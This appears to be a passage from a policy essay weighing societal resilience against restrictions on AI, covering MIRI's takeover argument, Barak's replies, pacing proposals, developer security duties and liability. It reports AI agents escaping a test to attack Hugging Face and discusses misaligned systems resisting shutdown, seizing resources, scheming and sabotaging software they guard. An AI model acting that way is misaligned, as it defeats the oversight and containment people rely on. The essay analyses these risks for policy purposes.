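Narayanan has also put a condition on the whole framework. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own capabilities. In July 2026, he called it correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but added that he was not very worried about it. An August 2026 essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* reported, from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan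 on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI to transform the world over "decades, not months or years".

The forecast stands, but its authors are less sure that it covers every case. That makes their advice on open-weight models harder to act on. They want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Their case for stronger defences doesn't depend on the forecast in the same way. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says gradual effects don't imply that AI resembles past technologies. But it suggests that some of their policy conclusions may be right, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down defensive capabilities.

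### Telling defence from attack in advance

Speeding up defence requires judging which technologies favour defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Software makers had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and the security industry paid for much of the work.

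In the internet's early years, worms spread from machine to machine, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Better operating systems and faster repairs later restored some balance. Someone judging the internet before then would probably have said it favoured attackers. Whether it did depended on how quickly defenders responded, which nobody could have predicted from the technology alone.

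Air filters and offline backups are easy to classify as defensive because they are of little use to an attacker. Tools that produce knowledge are harder to classify. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to assess how risky new chemical compounds are, but a poisoner could use the same tool to search for the most dangerous ones. Buterin's two aims can also conflict. An open-weight model that finds software flaws is decentralised because no company can take it away from its users, but those users could include a ransomware gang as well as a small hospital.

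Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that people can sometimes foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and that doing so can help even after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Buterin accepts that attackers may have the advantage in some fields, but thinks strong defences in others can make up for it. That is plausible for fraud, where a bank can refund the victim, but much less so for an engineered pandemic, where a single failure could kill millions. Funders can still start without a complete theory, by first supporting things that have no obvious use in an attack and giving riskier tools to defenders before anyone else.

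### The institutions resilience needs

Restrictions on AI mostly require action from governments and a few companies, while resilience also requires it from hospitals, utilities, software makers and many public agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is poor at organising this, and they blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades. By May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. They propose repairing ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies.

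That may be right in the long run, but it complicates their comparison. They judge restrictions by how governments would enforce them in practice, including any leaks, so they should judge resilience by what the same governments are likely to build. A hospital defence programme could fail because it is badly funded, just as a licensing scheme could fail because it is badly run.

This problem is harder for poorer countries. Bernardi and colleagues say that adaptation depends on institutions that can solve collective problems, and on organisations with enough money and technical skill to monitor AI risks and respond. Many countries have too few of either. A developer might release a model worldwide after judging that American banks and hospitals can withstand it, exposing people elsewhere who lack those defences. A cyberattack on the grid could cut power for much longer in a country with few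 electrical engineers. A new government facing an insurgency might have to answer AI-written propaganda in dozens of local languages, with no contacts at the companies whose platforms carry it. These cases are hypothetical, and some places may be less exposed because fewer of their services run on computers.

Some defences protect people in other countries too. A repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, and a company that refuses a dangerous order for DNA protects people in countries with no screening law. Poorer countries can buy other defences from abroad, though they then depend on foreign suppliers. But a working health service or a trusted election authority takes years to build and can't be imported. Restrictions on a model protect people even where local institutions are weak, for as long as the restrictions last. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this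 protection lasts only months, and that restrictions also keep the best defensive tools from the people who most need them. Both points are reasons to use any delay to strengthen the places with the weakest defences, for example by paying for vaccines and secure software there. Neither justifies treating the defences of the richest countries as proof that a model is safe to release everywhere.

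## The view that controlling AI itself should come first

The defences described so far have to withstand attacks by people who use AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied alignment for two decades, worries more about AI that acts against everyone, including the company that built it. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* is about superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If they are right, stronger hospitals and power grids would help very little, and people should either control a superintelligence or not build one.

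### Why outside defences might fail

MIRI's argument begins with training, in which developers automatically adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it. A system can score well while pursuing something slightly different from what its developers intended. MIRI compares this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar and fat because those once signalled good nutrition. That taste now gives people a weakness for junk food. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks must also keep pursuing its target when something gets in the way, as the chess program Stockfish does. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources would help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist people, even if it bore them no malice.

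Repair programmes usually start from weaknesses that someone already knows about. PwC gave Ireland's health service a list of them, and DNA companies compare orders with known dangerous sequences. MIRI argues that people could foresee a hundred new kinds of attack by a superintelligence and still miss most of them. It pictures a superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow the scientists down, but expects them to need fewer because they could plan carefully and run simulations, as designers of space probes do. They could prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to work. In the earlier two-layer calculation, this would keep d, the share of attacks that society's defences miss, close to 100% however much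 anyone spent on those defences.

Society also learns much of its resilience from failure, as it did with electricity. AI developers work the same way when they release a model, see what goes wrong and correct it. MIRI thinks this method fails when the first serious mistake could kill everyone. Harmless tests can't show beforehand whether an AI is safe, because an AI with no chance of seizing power may behave well for that reason alone. Backups and recovery plans are no use after extinction, so every other defence would have to work the first time. This part of the argument doesn't apply to scams or ransomware, because people recover from them.

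One answer is to use AI for defense. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AI to solve alignment, and the same objection applies to using it as a guard. A model that secretly pursued other goals could choose which flaws to leave in the software it repairs and remember where they were. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) is far more hopeful than MIRI, but he also doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve the problem for us. He expects powerful AI agents to be in wide use by the time AI can do expert safety research, and he doesn't think there is a single brilliant idea for it to find. He would rather devote a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and other protections all along.

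### Whether resilience encourages haste

MIRI calls the AI industry's alignment efforts minimal and says they often seem to serve as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation". Its main example is OpenAI, which announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later. Critics could make the same charge about resilience work, because a company that pays for hospital security can cite that spending when it argues for releasing a model sooner.

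This can happen without bad faith, because stronger defences do make some releases safer. Bernardi and colleagues count it as a benefit that a well-defended society could tolerate more open-weight models. Suppose a developer's safeguards miss 10% of attempts at some attack and society's defences miss 20% of those, so that 2% succeed. If society improves its defences until they miss only 10%, and the developer relaxes its safeguards in response until they miss 20%, then 2% still succeed. People get a more useful model but no extra safety, which may be acceptable if the attack is scam emails. But the relaxed safeguards also let through twice as many attempts at attacks that the new defences can't stop. If one of those attacks could cause a catastrophe, the investment in resilience has made the world more dangerous.

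It is unclear how often developers reason this way. According to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that companies might have to pace AI development to allow enough time for "society to harden". He was using society's lack of preparation as an argument for going slower, but a company could later use the same argument to justify speeding up if it decides that society has hardened enough. A sensible safeguard would be to count a defence in a release decision only if someone independent has tested it against the particular threat.

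### What MIRI wants instead

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely. It thinks this could take several generations of researchers. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", meaning the arrangements governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects. Governments would identify the developers, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who gives the order to shut down.

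A halt to AI development is the most extreme capability-modifying measure, and it is quite different from spending more on safety research. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would succeed, because too few experts can tell a good proposal from a deadly one and many people have incentives to oversell their own. Someone who accepts MIRI's whole argument therefore has reason to move money from hospital security to whatever makes a halt more likely, but little reason to move it to AI companies' alignment teams.

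MIRI's plan also requires critical infrastructure that can run without AI. The essay warns that shutting AI down will cost more as it becomes entangled with the economy, and says that people could still act to keep critical infrastructure from depending on it. Ireland's health service was able to switch off every computer in 2021 because its staff could still work, though badly, with pen and paper. A country whose hospitals and power stations could not run without AI would hesitate to use an off switch even in an emergency. MIRI also hopes that people who reject a ban will support the switch, because it would help in smaller mishaps, such as AI systems stuck in loops that flood the internet with traffic.

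### Barak's claim that humanity could survive

MIRI's conclusion depends on a superintelligence being stronger than everything that opposes it. Barak argues that "Humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence", because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. He compares such a superintelligence to North Korea, which is thought to have more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If North Korea had been sent back 200 years with its present weapons, it might have ruled the world, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person. Barak agrees that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us, but he expects there to be many.

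Barak treats intelligence as roughly proportional to computing power, which people use for attacks, defence, or neutral, profit-seeking work. Order holds today because societies spend much more on defence, policing and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. AI would strengthen both sides, so he expects order to continue as long as aligned systems dominate unaligned ones.

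Barak gives several reasons to think attackers would not gain an overwhelming advantage. The resources an attack requires may grow faster than its size, so that killing everyone is much harder than killing many. Defenders have often been the side that lacked intelligence, as at Pearl Harbor and on 11 September 2001. He also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which says that at some level of technology, civilisation will be devastated by default. He thinks aligned superintelligences would discover dangerous technologies first and leave time to prepare.

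Barak and Edelman make a related argument in an earlier essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They say the contest to consider is between an AI with long-term plans and humans with their own AI tools. Because the world is chaotic, they expect extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns in long-term strategy. They want more work on prevention, such as software with a mathematical proof of its security, which would also stop today's human criminals. This argument for resilience doesn't depend on AI ever turning hostile. Its weak point is that an attack may not need a long-term strategy. An AI that is only very good at finding software flaws could do a lot of damage within hours.

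In Barak's model, the computing power an attacker needs depends on the balance between attack and defence. Let r be the amount of defensive computing needed to cancel one unit of attacking computing. If a tenth of the world's computing power goes to defence, an attacker needs more than a tenth to win when r is 1, but only just over a thousandth when r is 100. Most computing power is neutral and doesn't help until someone redirects it.

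Commenters on the post thought r could easily be that high for some weapons. Their main example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. One commenter guessed that 50 experts could in principle make them, and that more than 5,000 might be needed to keep deaths below 30%, partly because antibiotics for people would not save crops and other plants. Another thought they would be too hard to make and that people could ultimately counter them. Barak, who said he was not a biology expert, thought 5,000 people preparing for an attack would have a good chance against 50. These were all guesses, so the example illustrates a dangerous imbalance but does not establish that one exists.

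Another reply was that defenders must cope with every dangerous technology, perhaps several within a few years. If ten such technologies appeared and society had an independent 95% chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Barak's point that r is never infinite doesn't solve this problem. One commenter noted that deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but nobody could have done it in 1825.

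The reply I find hardest to answer in Barak's terms concerns how many of the AI systems would be aligned.

Companies use similar training methods, so a flaw in one system may exist in all of them. Suppose ten systems have equal computing power and each has a 10% chance of being misaligned. The chance that most of them are misaligned is about one in 7,000 if the failures are independent, but one in ten if any flaw would affect all of them. Commenters also feared that developers who skimped on alignment would move faster, so the most powerful systems would usually be misaligned. Barak answered that alignment makes AI useful, so customers will pay for it. The commenters replied that a scheming AI would seem just as useful until it no longer needed to.

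Barak's position therefore requires that no single system gets far ahead of the rest, that aligned systems control most of the computing power, that enough of it goes to defence, and that no weapon favours attackers too heavily. His critics' case requires only one of these conditions to fail badly. MIRI's estimate of over 90% also assumes that present methods normally produce misaligned systems and that such a system would exploit the failure. Some critics are much less pessimistic than MIRI. One thought a war against a rogue AI might be winnable, though everyone might have to live inside the equivalent of a high-security laboratory.

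Barak's conclusion is also more modest than his heading. He says only that no absolute level of intelligence makes one misaligned system fatal, which is not a promise of safety. The defenders in his argument are aligned AI systems, so it doesn't support pursuing resilience instead of alignment research.

### Slowing down to buy time

Many people inside AI companies think AI is developing too fast for safety research and society's defences to keep up, and want to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies, governments and the public "may need the option to buy time" so that they can deal with new risks, improve security and build up oversight. Competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the necessary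 tools. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, list Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the signatories.

The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter asks only for the means to slow down later, though news coverage described it as a call for a slowdown. People with very different fears could sign it because it doesn't call for an actual slowdown. The tools for slowing down would probably resemble parts of MIRI's off switch, since nobody can enforce a slower pace without knowing who is training what.

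In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

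Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI, which talks of generations, would consider that far too short. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to use the time to improve their operations, alignment, testing and understanding of what happens inside models, all of which is work on AI itself. He also wants time for public deliberation, but Altman's phrase about hardening society is closer to a case for resilience.

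### What has happened since

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked instead for laws to slow development. Under his proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next generation, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait, and could block the training or release of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though he proposed no specific levels.

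Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. It postponed the start of its next model's main training from November to January 2027, and may postpone it again. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before a new leading model may help improve its successor. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

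Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile kept releasing advanced models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says Anthropic released two in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead by example, and that this encourages others to race too. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

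Governments have done less. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That month, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives urged its leaders to act "before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with AI companies backs steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, but neither limits the pace of AI development.

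The proposed delays are short compared with the work they are meant to allow. Gaining a year would take four to six waits of 60 to 90 days, and only if the developer could make no progress with its older models in the meantime. Outside defences can take much longer than a year to put in place. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of producing digital fingerprints of files. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020, and six extra weeks would not have changed that.

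Barak's views on governments have also become gloomier. In 2025 he took the COVID-19 lockdowns as evidence that governments can mobilise quickly. In March 2026, on Windows on Theory, he wrote that it is hard to overestimate a "government's capability for inaction". Both can be true, because governments locked down after the virus had begun to spread, which is different from preparing for a danger that has not arrived. A society that acts only after the first disaster can still reduce the harm from ransomware, but it would be too late for the kind of attack that MIRI fears. The time gained by slowing down is therefore most useful if governments and companies decide beforehand how to use it.

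## Three views of what AI developers owe

Slowing AI development helps only if someone uses the time to prepare, and people disagree about how much of that work belongs to the companies that train AI models. Some think a developer only has to secure and test its own systems. Others think developers should also supply or pay for some of society's defences. A third group thinks that protecting hospitals and water supplies is a job for governments and operators. Nearly everyone thinks developers must safeguard their own models, so the dispute is about what else they owe.

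### Keeping their own systems secure

On the narrowest view, a developer should protect its models from theft, contain them during tests, evaluate what they can do and disclose the results. In *Why Security Comes First*, an essay from just before Donald Trump returned to office, Brundage argues that protecting AI from theft and tampering is even more urgent than preventing accidents, which he calls safety, because nobody can keep a model under control while strangers are copying it or poisoning its training data. He also thinks safety research can catch up later more easily than security can, because a reasonably safe AI system could help make its successor safer, while secure chips and data centres take years to design and build.

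The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the parameters it learns in training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief who steals the weights gets nearly all the model's value for almost nothing, and can run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should usually stop.

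| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Extra login checks, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
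| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The hardware limits work because models are so large. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks, which gives the defenders time to notice. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the top one. Some thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

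RAND judged level 5 impossible in 2024. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Security Priorities* that private investment could get a developer to level 3 in about a year and to level 4 in two to three, but that level 5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make level 5 available sooner, by 2028 or 2029, with their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, though they aren't sure that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Companies don't publish their level, but Thiergart guessed in an undated talk, *Security*, that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3.

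Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI risk, argues that securing AI systems needs people more than securing critical infrastructure does. Chaver estimates that about 120 people, many of them part-time, work on five problems in securing AI systems, compared with 150 to 200 on securing critical infrastructure. These numbers are fairly close, so the argument depends more on Chaver's claim that governments and companies already give critical infrastructure more money and attention.

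AI developers who secure their own systems also protect outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Better containment would have prevented the attack, regardless of Hugging Face's own defences.

Brundage's argument is a good reason to start with security, but it doesn't show that a developer's duties end there. A developer can guard its weights perfectly and still leave society exposed, because a paying customer can misuse the model without stealing it, and a competitor can release a similar one for anyone to download. The ideas behind a model are also harder to guard than its weights, since researchers can let them slip in casual conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore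 and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

### Helping to defend everyone else

The first argument for a wider duty is that developers create much of the new exposure. A hospital has no say in whether a company releases a model that is good at finding software flaws, yet some of those flaws will be in the hospital's computers. The company earns money from the model and learns from its own tests, months in advance, what attackers may soon be able to do.

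*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to deployers. A company that sells AI agents to essential services makes society more vulnerable to those agents' failures, but it can reduce the harm by giving customers ways to stop an agent, see what it did and reverse its mistakes.

Developers have publicly accepted part of this duty. In August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the signatories. The letter says leading AI companies should provide model access, training, hands-on support and "significant funding", especially for critical infrastructure operators with small budgets, but it does not specify how much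 funding. It also calls on every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgent, and on governments to coordinate and fund the effort.

Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security company Xcape, criticised the request for public money. He told CPO Magazine that the proposal had a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" about it, and he wanted the signatories to risk substantial money of their own. His objection also suggests a problem with letting developers supply the defences themselves. A company that gives a hospital free access to its model also gains a future customer, and the hospital may get the donor's product when it needed better backups. Developers could avoid this by paying into a fund that someone else runs.

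*Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, from the American consumer group Public Citizen, accuses the companies of fighting safeguards while issuing warnings. In comments published by Common Dreams, JB Branch, who works on AI policy at the group, argued that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action also justifies binding rules for the companies creating it. On that view, even a generous contribution to hospitals would not excuse a developer from oversight.

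### Leaving protection to governments and operators

People who would leave protection to governments and operators point out that an AI company knows little about running a water supply, while the operator's engineers know which pumps can stop for an hour. Governments can raise taxes, compel operators to act and decide which services to protect first, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* makes part of this argument, saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. A developer could agree and still pay for some of the work.

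Governments may also have to help protect the AI companies. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that no single company can defend the infrastructure AI runs on, because its weaknesses span multiple companies. The group wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure.

A mandate is of little use without the information and powers to carry it out. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software flaws and set priorities for fixing them. It also created a 30-day government review of the most capable models before deployment, but the review is voluntary, so the government still relies on developers to cooperate. In 2025, the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the British government lacked the powers to intervene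 in an AI crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). Many operators also lack money and staff. Ireland's health service knew its own hospitals well in 2021, but that did not make up for its tiny security team.

### A measure worth buying that nobody buys

Companies left to themselves would buy too little protection. Suppose a security measure costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected losses (the possible losses multiplied by their probability). The developer would bear only $2 million of those losses, and the rest would fall on hospitals, utilities and their customers. Society would gain $90 million from the measure, but the developer wouldn't buy it because it would lose $8 million by doing so.

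The others may not buy the measure either. If 1,000 organisations share the remaining $98 million equally, each expects to lose $98,000, far less than the measure costs. If each paid $10,000, they could buy it together and each be $88,000 better off. But each would gain more if the other 999 paid, and someone would have to organise them.

Brundage describes the same problem in protecting model weights. The company pays for the protection, but a theft may harm a whole country or the world. The company might never notice a theft, and the public might never hear of it, so even the company's reputation may not suffer. A developer that slows down to improve its security can also lose ground to a competitor that doesn't.

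### Ways to change the sum

Liability, meaning a legal obligation to pay for harm, would raise the developer's share of the loss. In the example, the developer would buy the measure once it expected to pay for more than 10% of the damage. Liability is hard to establish for ordinary crime, because the victim would have to show which model the attacker used and that it made a difference. Full compensation could also make operators careless, since a hospital that expects to recover every loss has less reason to test its backups.

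Liability also deters less when a disaster could cost more than the developer can pay. Suppose the expected loss of $100 million comes from a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster. A developer with $500 million in assets can't pay more than that, so even full liability costs it only $5 million in expectation, and it still won't spend $10 million on prevention. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A legal scholar, writing in Lawfare and in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), proposes making the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible one can pay. The proposal is modeled on the American system in which insurers cover a failed competitor's policyholders. In the example, the other developers would face up to $95 million in expected losses, which would give them a strong reason to pay for the preventive measure or insist on it. However, careful companies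 would pay for careless ones, perhaps without any power to inspect them.

A levy would charge all developers and spend the money on protective measures. Nobody would have to trace an attack to a particular model, so a levy suits fraud and ransomware better than liability does. But a flat charge doesn't reward a developer for being careful, and whoever runs the fund has to choose measures that work. A government also can't easily collect from a foreign company that gives its model away.

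A legal duty would require the developer to buy the measure. Such duties work best where the right action is clear and an inspector can check it, such as keeping the model weights on a few monitored systems. Gekker and colleagues suggest baseline security requirements for all AI developers, partly so that none falls behind its competitors by complying. Duties work less well where the best defence changes every few months, or where the regulator has to ask the company what to require.

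Gekker and colleagues would also consider a safe harbour, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it follows verified good practice. Larry Clinton, who heads the Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, calls liability protection the strongest way to change companies' behaviour. But a safe harbour can also weaken liability. If the official standard costs $3 million to meet and leaves out the $10 million measure, a developer shielded from lawsuits by meeting the standard has no reason to buy the measure as well.

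With public funding, the government could pay the whole $10 million and still save society far more. In principle it could pay just over $8 million and let the developer pay the rest, because the developer gains $2 million from the measure. But the government would need to know how much the developer gains, and the developer has an incentive to understate it. Public money is the most direct way to help a hospital that can't afford its own defences. But it makes taxpayers cover costs that AI companies helped to create, which was McFarlane's complaint. A levy could recover some of the money. Clinton also suggests using existing budgets, by having the government buy AI only from companies that follow recognised security practices.

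Liability suits damage that investigators can trace to one company, such as damage caused by an agent that escapes a test, and a legal duty suits the protection of model weights. A levy or public funding seems more practical for defences that many operators share.

### Whether "resilience" passes the burden on

Critics suspect that talk of resilience is a way to avoid all of these remedies. Simons and colleagues describe the objection that the word can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people exposed to it, who are then told to adjust. They note that technology companies have used the word to publicize their philanthropy and to argue against regulation.

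Their study of Microsoft gives the suspicion some support. They searched 21 of the company's public documents for 306 keywords, kept 142 relevant passages and sorted them under 16 signs of a contribution to resilience. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience also helps sell products, such as security tools and controls on what each agent may do. It was weaker on firm limits, emergency shutdown, repairing harm to others and disclosing incidents. Its guidance also left customers with much of the responsibility for safe use. The study covers only one company's public documents, so it can't show what Microsoft does privately or represent the whole industry. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies mainly invest in protection that benefits them.

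Simons and colleagues reply that resilience has a fuller meaning in social science. It includes changing institutions and giving people better access to resources, so a plan that only tells hospitals to cope would fall short. Planning to adapt also doesn't require treating AI's progress as inevitable. Bernardi and colleagues, for example, want both adaptation and restrictions on models. Attackers can already download capable models, so hospitals need protection from attacks that use them, whatever governments decide about future models.

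That answers the objection to the idea better than the objection to how companies use it. A hospital's need for better backups doesn't settle who should pay for them, and a company can take advantage of this by praising resilience without mentioning money. A resilience plan should therefore specify who will do each piece of work and who will pay for it.

### Five tests for assigning a duty

Such a plan can start by assigning duties to whoever causes the risk. By this standard, a company that tests AI agents should have to contain them during the tests, because it would have caused any escape. It should not have to compensate the victims of criminals who used a competitor's open-weight model. Many real cases fall in between, because a criminal chooses to attack, a developer supplies the tool and an operator leaves an old flaw unrepaired.

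A duty also has to fall on someone who can carry it out. RAND urged developers to cut the number of people with access to their model weights, and thought most of its urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year. But requiring a developer to single-handedly stop a foreign state's top-priority operation would fail, because a private company can't run a national counterintelligence service.

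Someone else again may have the relevant knowledge. It is reasonable to require developers to warn software makers and operators about what a new model can attack, since developers see the model's test results first. They shouldn't have to decide when a water company updates the computers that control its pumps, because a mistimed update could cut off a town's water. *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) reports that experts at a panel in Washington urged AI developers and infrastructure providers to cooperate more.

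The open letter asks every organisation to upgrade or replace insecure systems. A large bank can afford to do this, but a small water utility with one technician probably can't. If the utility were required to do it without extra funding, it would either break the rules or raise water bills, so someone else may need to pay for the work.

The last question is who has the right to decide. A developer may hold back its own model because it thinks the model is dangerous, but it has no comparable right to choose which country's hospitals deserve protection first, or how much danger the public should accept in return for cheaper AI. Elected governments have a better claim to make those choices, though they can choose badly or lack the legal powers to act.

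Few duties pass all five tests when one party bears them alone, but many can be divided among several parties. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in the software that controls water pumps. The developer can report the flaw privately to the software's maker, which writes a fix. The utility installs the fix when it can safely stop the pumps, by a deadline that a regulator sets. If the utility can't afford the work, a levy or public fund pays for it.

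## Whether software defenders can keep pace with AI-assisted attackers

When an AI company, a software maker and a water utility share the work of fixing a flaw, they protect the utility only if they finish before an attacker exploits the flaw. AI has made flaws much faster to find, but most of the work that follows still depends on people. As a result, AI could leave defenders less safe even if it helps them find more flaws.

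### One skill, two uses

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading stored passwords or taking over the computer. Defenders and attackers look for flaws in the same way, by studying the code and trying inputs the program may not handle correctly. A defender then writes a patch to correct the code, while an attacker writes an exploit to take advantage of the flaw. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers.

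Garfinkel and Dafoe studied in 2019 what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their result for cybersecurity as showing that extra investment tends to help the attacker while both sides spend little, and the defender once both spend a lot.

A hypothetical program with 100 flaws shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). That is nine flaws when tools are weak and p is 10%. The number rises to 25 when p is 50%, then falls to nine at 90% and about one at 99%.

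Defenders do much worse if they can't fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share f, the attacker can use 100 × p × (1 − f × p) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes half | If it fixes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 82 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 89 |

If the defender fixes less than half of the flaws it finds, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. The example assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If they use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender only where it has fixed them.

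*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes the related point that the original result assumes companies will invest in defence. An attacker who invests a little will beat a defender who invests nothing. Having a better model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that the leading developer may have little advantage left once a field nears a ceiling on performance. If two models find nearly every flaw in a program, the defender gains little from owning the better one, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

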